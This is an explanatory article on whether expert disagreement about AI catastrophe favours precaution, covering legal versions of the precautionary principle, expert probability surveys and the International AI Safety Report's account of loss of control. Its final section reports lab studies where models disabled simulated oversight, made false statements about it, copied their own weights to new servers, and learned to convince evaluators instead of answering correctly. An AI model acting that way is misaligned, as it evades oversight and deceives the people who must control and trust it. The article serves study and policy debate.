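# Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe as a reason for or against precaution

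## What precaution requires and what is in dispute

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that the harm will occur. It comes from environmental and health policy, where regulators had often waited for proof that a product was dangerous and got it too late; asbestos is a standard example. German officials built environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that variations on the idea had entered at least fourteen international documents.

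Lawyers and philosophers now apply the precautionary principle to artificial intelligence, and in particular to AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm from AI, up to human extinction. Researchers set different thresholds for catastrophe, so a probability estimate means little unless we know which harms its author counted. Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and some deny that it could happen at all. Some opponents of regulation treat this disagreement as a reason not to act yet, while other people see it as a reason for governments to be careful. Which side has the better case depends partly on what the principle requires, and that differs considerably between its various wordings.

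### The Rio clause

One of the most influential wordings of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

The damage must be serious or irreversible, but it need not be both. Human extinction is both, so there is little dispute about this condition in the AI debate. The meaning of "threats" is harder to settle, because the clause contains no test for telling a threat from a conjecture.

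Because the drafters wrote "full" certainty, an official who wants to wait because the danger is not completely proven breaks the rule. Waiting because there is no evidence of danger at all may not break it, since it is then doubtful that a threat exists. The clause sets no boundary between these two cases. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, point out that full scientific certainty never exists. If so, the condition holds for every decision and cannot by itself identify the cases that call for precaution.

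Economists usually call a measure "cost-effective" when no cheaper one would give the same protection. Someone can therefore accept Principle 15 and still oppose, for example, a ban on training large AI models because they think a cheaper measure would protect people just as well. Uncertainty still matters, because comparing measures requires estimating how much harm each would avert, and the experts disagree about that too.

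Finally, the clause concerns environmental degradation, which AI catastrophe is not, or not mainly. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that treaties and courts have since applied the principle to public health and consumer safety, and that it now extends to any existential risk to humanity. They also cite Arie Trouwborst, a scholar who in 2007 limited its scope in general international law to the environment. So lawyers still contest the extension. The reasoning behind the principle seems easier to extend than the law. If incomplete proof doesn't justify leaving a river polluted, it is hard to see why it would justify inaction where the possible harm is worse.

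### The parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three-part structure. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out and criticises this structure. The *damage condition* specifies the harm that an activity might do. The *knowledge condition* specifies what people must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. The *remedy* is what they should do once both conditions hold. The knowledge condition supplies the principle's trigger, meaning the kind and amount of evidence needed before the principle applies.

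Different entries in the three slots produce very different rules:

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Anything short of full certainty, with no stated minimum | Do not cite uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautionary measures; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
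| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Nobody fully understands the effects | Do not proceed with the activity |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Take the precaution against it |

Manson formulated the catastrophe principle in order to reject it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. The usual reply is that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, a precaution against one catastrophe might lead to another, and a rule that applies to any possible catastrophe would then forbid the precaution too. A usable rule must therefore require more than the mere possibility of catastrophe before it applies.

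Turner and Hartzell raise the opposite worry, that the more evidence a precautionary rule demands, the less it helps in the uncertain cases it was meant for. A strict enough threshold would turn the rule back into an ordinary demand for proof. Much of the dispute about AI is over where to set the threshold between these extremes, and whether a field whose experts disagree can meet it.

Precaution includes more than bans, though people often hear the word that way. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of remedy: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair it. For AI, these would range from not building a system to, for instance, requiring its developer to carry insurance. The economist Alan Randall ties the strength of the remedy to the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat, in a formula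 that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*: evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. Under a rule like this, weak evidence of an extreme harm might be enough to require accident reporting but far from enough for a moratorium.

### Weak and strong versions

Wiener and Rogers sort the many formulations by the work that uncertainty does in them.

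In the weakest group, which includes Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction. Principle 15 rules out only that one argument, so, as Turner and Hartzell observe, a person who takes no precautions still complies as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as the reason. A government that declines to regulate AI because it prefers faster economic growth has not violated Principle 15, but one that declines only because nobody has proved the danger has violated it.

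More demanding versions of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty does justify action. People usually cite the statement from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, which holds that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. This requires someone to act, but what they should do is less clear because, as Wiener and Rogers note, people who do not know what causes a harm will also struggle to say what would prevent it. Lawyers also argue about whether the principle creates a duty at all. Druzin and colleagues favour a reading that obliges states to act against serious threats, but they also describe a weaker one that only gives a state a defence when someone challenges restrictions it has chosen to impose.

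The strongest versions shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to carry out a potentially risky activity must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread statement also contains this demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a duty to show safety up to a certain threshold, although critics have sometimes wrongly attacked it as a demand for absolute proof. Sunstein stresses in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong version, unlike the weak one, also covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible. It therefore applies in more cases than the Rio clause and requires more in each.

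Sunstein rejects the strong version because every option, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks would forbid them all. Sachs (2011) defends it in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their products. Druzin and colleagues would place the burden of proof on AI developers, but they concede that this reading does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice held in a dispute about pulp mills on the River Uruguay that a precautionary approach may be relevant without reversing the burden of proof.

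The weak version attracts much less opposition. Sunstein himself grants that regulators should not have to be certain of harm before acting, and that even a low risk may be enough. A critic of AI regulation can accept this and still hold that expert disagreement differs from a lack of certainty.

### Certainty and consensus

Lack of certainty means that the available evidence does not settle whether a harm will occur or how likely it is. Lack of consensus means that qualified people disagree about a question, whatever the state of the evidence. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone.

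In 2002, Wiener and Rogers compared death by lightning with death by cellphone radiation. They wrote that both might be improbable, but the second was far more uncertain because people were unsure whether cellphones caused brain tumours at all. If every specialist at the time had said they were unsure, the experts would have agreed with one another, but the risk would still have been uncertain.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented an example, also used by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that can be adapted to show the reverse case. A lake seems to be dying for reasons that nobody fully understands, and someone proposes adding iron acetate to the water. One scientific opinion is that this will save the lake and nothing else will, another is that the lake will recover by itself, and a third is that it will die either way. Suppose, though Hansson does not specify this, that each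 opinion has its own camp and that each camp is quite sure. The scientists then have no consensus, even though none of them feels uncertain. Suppose also that the first camp has run a decisive experiment that the other two have not read about. The evidence then settles the question, but the experts still disagree.

Unlike the three camps, the official who has to decide about the lake is uncertain, because she cannot tell which of their confident and incompatible answers is right. One could argue that Principle 15 applies because of her uncertainty. One could also argue that "scientific certainty" refers to the state of the evidence, in which case she needs someone to assess the evidence rather than count the camps. The Rio text mentions certainty but not consensus. The main dispute is whether the principle covers disagreement among experts and, if it does, what follows.

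Druzin and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction for AI. They separate activities that scientists agree are risky, activities whose risks scientists accept as possible but cannot put a likelihood on, and activities where scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all. They put extinction from AI in the last group, then apply the Rio wording about missing certainty to it directly, as if disagreement were just another form of uncertainty. Their classification is also slightly inconsistent, because they write elsewhere in the article that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, which would place AI in the second group. This matters because a critic of precaution has a stronger argument if experts disagree about whether there is a threat than if they disagree only about its size.

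### Risk, ambiguity and loss of control

In everyday use a risk is a chance of harm, and Wiener and Rogers use the word for the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Decision theorists mean something narrower: a situation of risk is one in which people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as at a roulette table. When the probabilities themselves are unknown or in dispute, the situation is one of ambiguity. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "uncertainty" for nearly the same thing, and "ignorance" for the worse case where people do not know all the possible outcomes.)

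Hansson's lake example shows why the difference matters. He gave a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the side effects of the iron, which would harm animals that drink the water.

| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under risk, adding iron gains 7 points if the first opinion is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it is better on average when the probability of the first opinion exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. Under ambiguity nobody can supply that probability, and two rules that both sound cautious lead to opposite choices. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is doing nothing (−12 against −17 for adding iron). Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight and selects the one with the smallest maximum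 shortfall. That is adding iron, which could fall short by at most 5 points, against 7 for doing nothing. Hansson regarded the maximin answer as the precautionary one, while other writers have preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone.

The term "loss of control" also recurs in the debate about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to guide, uses it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It finds that expert opinion on how likely this is varies greatly. Other researchers do not all define the term the same way, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports too little support for a common definition in either writing about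 AI or other safety-critical industries.

Loss of control and catastrophe are also separate events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for instance if someone used AI to make a biological weapon. Two experts can therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control" and for "extinction" without contradicting each other.

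### The two rival arguments

A blog post by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, suggests that a precautionary rule applies only above some threshold of scientific knowledge, which a field may not have reached if its experts contradict one another about AI catastrophe. Those who argue for holding off start from this doubt and conclude that governments should wait until the experts agree more closely before acting against that particular danger.

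The opposing argument, which Druzin and colleagues make in legal form, is that the danger is serious enough to count when many qualified people believe AI could do irreversible harm on the largest scale and their colleagues cannot show that they are wrong. Experts might agree only after the harm has happened, so their disagreement is itself a reason to take protective measures now.

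## How far apart the experts are: the surveys

Both arguments assume that experts disagree about AI catastrophe. Since 2016, several groups have tried to measure how much they disagree by asking them for probabilities. The figures run from about 0.1% to 95%. Much of that gap exists because the researchers asked different people about different harms over different periods, rather than because the experts disagree.

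### The newest forecasts

The newest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project whose members forecast the progress and effects of AI. LEAP defines experts broadly. For a round in 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The round also included 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public.

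The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results of its panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

The experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed faster AI progress. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 increased more than twelvefold.

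Each set of figures assumes a particular scenario, so neither is anyone's overall estimate. If these two scenarios were the only possible ones, someone who accepted all the medians and gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8%. Giving rapid progress a 50% chance would raise that to 6%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still have overall estimates that differ by about a factor of two.

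The institute's summary gives only medians for these questions, which don't show how far apart the forecasts were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, gives quartiles for another LEAP question. That question, from 2025, was about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The lower quartile was 30% and the upper was 81%, so a quarter of the panel put the probability at 30% or lower and another quarter put it at 81% or higher.

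Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the panel's early forecasts into two parts, the uncertainty that each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. Each part made up roughly half. This is a measurement of the difference between lack of certainty and lack of consensus, and it suggests that if all the experts came to agree tomorrow, about half of the variation would still be there. (The analysis predates the ninth round, so it doesn't cover the catastrophe questions.)

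### A lower threshold and a more worried panel

Researchers who count smaller harms as catastrophes get much higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. An outcome was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

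The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation. With what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The risks overlap, so adding the 24 figures would count some disasters several times.

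The Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% for 2030 under rapid progress concern very different events, so they don't contradict each other. The Delphi threshold of a million deaths is less than one eight-hundredth of LEAP's, and a financial loss of $100 billion can meet the Delphi definition even if nobody dies. In LEAP, a loss of that size belongs to a category far below catastrophe, events that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event before the end of 2050.

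Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that small changes in the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. They also report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the highest figure. This interval is for the panel's average, not the range of expert opinion, and individual experts' estimates may be far outside it.

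People who work on preventing AI catastrophe give the highest estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in that field, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

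This sample does not represent expert opinion in general, because people rarely attend such a meeting unless they already think the danger deserves their time. The spread of answers is more interesting than the middle, because these attendees mostly share a concern, yet a quarter of them gave 14% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. They may have differed partly because they were estimating different things. Several distinguished extinction from disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

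Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers even more recently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes them as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and dates the poll to 1–9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. Neither account states what counted as a catastrophe. With so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points in each direction, so the poll can't show whether opinion moved after the summer's AI security incidents.

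### The AI Impacts series

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that asked AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the full wording of all three. The first asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how probable it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before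 and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first version, from 1,321 answers.

The mean answer (16.2%) was about three times the median (5%) because some respondents gave much higher probabilities than the rest. The lower half of respondents averaged at most 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4% (twice 16.2, minus 5). Although the median respondent thought the outcome unlikely, a sizeable group thought it was a serious possibility.

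Quoting only the median therefore hides the most worried respondents, while the mean gives their answers a lot of influence. Journalists also confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported the 5% median as a mean, which makes the average answer look less than a third of its actual value.

The median hardly changed up to 2023. It was 5% in 2016, and in 2022 and 2023 it was 5% on every version of the question except one, where it was 10%. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

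This time the median on the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers in total, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and, after rounding, the same mean.

A doubled median sounds like a large change of opinion, but I-shaped clusters of round answers make medians jumpy.

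The answers cluster at values such as 5% and 10%, with few in between, so a small group can move the median from one value to the next. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% was already between 41% and 51% on the three versions. Once that share passes one half, the median becomes 10%. The mean moves more smoothly, and it rose by only about two points.

The results were also well over a year old when they appeared. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

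### How much of the spread is real

Small changes of wording can produce differences that look like differences of opinion. In 2023, the question about human inability to control AI got a median of 10%, higher than the question about catastrophe from AI in general. The group's answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more probable than all kinds together. No individual made this mistake, because each person saw only one version, but groups chosen at random should hold similar views. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

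How a question is asked has larger effects on forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second group's in 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. For the first event, respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who named years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

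The median probability respondents gave for catastrophe was 5%, whether the question set a limit of 100 years or no limit. They may expect any such disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. LEAP's experts forecast for several dates, and their medians rise steadily with each later date.

Lowering the threshold of harm can greatly shrink the disagreement, at least in relative terms. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years,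 the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about 167 to 32, although the gap in percentage points grew. Since the institute picked people from opposite camps, neither ratio describes experts in general.

People who write "5%" may not mean it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million may feel that they should answer a survey with a whole number between 0 and 100. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

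AI Impacts replies that a person with a tiny number in mind would enter 0% or 1%, that such confusion would not explain the many answers of 10% and above, and that the effect has appeared in only one experiment. The reply is persuasive about people who have a definite tiny number in mind, but less so about people who have no number in mind and pick 5% to express "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts also concedes that some of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller chances. This barely affects the mean or median, but whole-number answers therefore hide disagreement among sceptics, who may all enter "0" even if their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

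Researchers can also misreport what they asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it presented the answers to one question as plain probabilities, although it had asked panellists to predict other panellists' views. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### The critics of the 2023 survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who distrust the AI Impacts results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many questions took an "existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task.

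The results allow a rough check of that second complaint. One question assumed such machines would exist and asked how good or bad they would be for humans. On that question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, compared with 41% to 51% on the three versions that did not mention such machines. The assumption doesn't seem to have raised these percentages, although the questions differ in other ways too.

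Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it named no mechanism by which humanity would die out. AI Impacts tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they respond, which partly answers this objection, but it admits that nobody knows how the probability divides between literal extinction, disempowerment and something else. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes. A figure of 5% may therefore cover several outcomes, and it would be wrong to report it as the chance that everyone dies.

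Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey did not invite researchers from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please any funder because funding for this work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money goes to respondents, who are paid $50 each so that people other than enthusiasts will reply.

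About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader suspected that unworried researchers had been less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts points out that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't be the reason for the result.

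That evidence helps against the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, the number may reflect little expertise. Dietterich similarly told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough estimates and says that experts' answers vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate.

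Even if every researcher who didn't answer the fourth survey considers the risk to be zero, about 760 people (51% of 1,489) gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. They would be a small minority of the field, nearly 4% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to, but still several hundred published AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* that the general belief in a more than minuscule risk matters more than the exact percentage.

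A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much the choice of audience can matter. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued there that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin and Soares asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour. These were mostly not AI experts, and they had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the ten who described themselves as experts on the topic, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

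### The results by threshold of harm

The table is ordered from the least to the most demanding definition of harm. Only rows that use the same definition are comparable, and even those differ in who answered and in the date by which the harm would have to occur.

| Harm that counts | Who answered | Deadline | Centre | Spread or other detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | Median 62% | Superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
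| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more |
| Death of over 10% of people within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | Summary gives medians only |
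| Extinction or a million-year collapse | 22 people chosen for their disagreement (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2100 | 0.12% (sceptical), 20% (concerned) | Not a representative sample |
| Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 41–51% gave at least 10%, across three wordings |
| The same | AI authors, December 2024 (Portfolio) | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 51% gave at least 10%, 26% at least 25% |
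| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Quartiles 14% and 50%, range 5–95% |

### What the experts agree on

Most survey respondents treat AI catastrophe as possible but disagree about how likely it is. Even the sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 800. Druzin and colleagues' classification leaves it unclear whether experts dispute the existence of a threat or only its size. Among survey respondents, the dispute is mostly about size, though researchers who reject the whole question may be less likely to respond.

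In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

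LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents favoured more safety research, but they were split on whether to slow AI down. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

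## What the International AI Safety Report says about loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing the field has to an official account of what experts agree and disagree about. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. For each report, a team of researchers assesses the evidence and writes a single text, which many other experts then review. Surveys, by contrast, collect separate answers from people who may never have discussed the question with one another.

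### Who writes the Report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three editions of the report. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was an interim version with 75 contributors. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, which is 220 pages long according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

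A team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of this panel. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so reviewers have no veto. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

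Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest.

The Report's contributors include people on both sides of the debate about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, were senior advisers on the 2025 and 2026 editions. Arvind Narayanan was also a senior adviser on both editions, and Sayash Kapoor was in their writing groups. Narayanan and Kapoor have jointly argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent critic who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, has advised on all three editions.

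For the interim version, the chair and secretariat sought consensus on the panel and let members record any remaining objections. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on human rights and social effects, but did not object to the passage on loss of control.

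Both full editions state that they recommend no specific policies, so nobody can fairly cite the Report as endorsing or rejecting regulation. The interim version came closer to taking a side. Bengio wrote in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing AI's risks. This is a mild remedy, and it concerned the risks of general-purpose AI as a whole. Still, he acknowledged that the contributors disagreed about those risks, and he evidently did not think this stopped the principle from applying.

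### The wording in three editions

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
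| Experts' views on its likelihood | Implausible; likely; or low likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely; or modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe |
| Period | None stated | The next several years | None stated |
| Current systems | No significant risk | Not capable of it | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but not enough for it |
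| Account of the disagreement | Hard to resolve without an agreed method for assessing likelihood | Evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Different views on future capabilities, propensities and deployment |

The biggest change in how the International AI Safety Report covers loss of control is the number of camps it divides experts into. In 2024 and 2025 it described three, one of which thought loss of control was likely. The 2026 report describes two, and puts everyone who takes the risk seriously in the same camp, whether they put it at 2% or 90%. The likelihood assigned by the middle camp also rose from "low" in the 2024 report to "modest" in the 2025 one.

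These changes don't show that expert opinion moved. The International AI Safety Report cites no poll for any of the three versions, and the time frame also changed. The 2025 wording applied to loss of control "within the next several years", while the 2026 wording set no deadline. An expert who thinks AI could escape human control in the 2040s might therefore call this implausible under the 2025 wording but count among the worried under the 2026 wording.

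Other parts hardly changed between the two full editions. Both say that expert opinion "varies greatly" and that some experts believe the outcome could be as severe as human extinction. Both also use the same words to describe the main difficulty for officials, who must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous".

The scenarios in the 2026 chapter concern what the report calls active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody meaningfully checks them. The 2025 edition calls this passive loss of control and notes that researchers have studied it much less. An expert who worries mainly about the passive kind could sincerely call the 2026 scenarios implausible.

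### Three sources of disagreement

The International AI Safety Report traces the dispute to three questions: what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A severe loss of control would occur only if the worrying answer to all three were correct.

The capabilities relevant to loss of control include deceiving people, carrying out long plans without help, recognising tests and copying oneself to other computers. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough, and some think AI will never have it. The evidence up to late 2025 came mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights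 (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get computing power from cloud companies. They usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them.

A system that could undermine human control might still never do so. Someone could instruct it to, but the more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise because people reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

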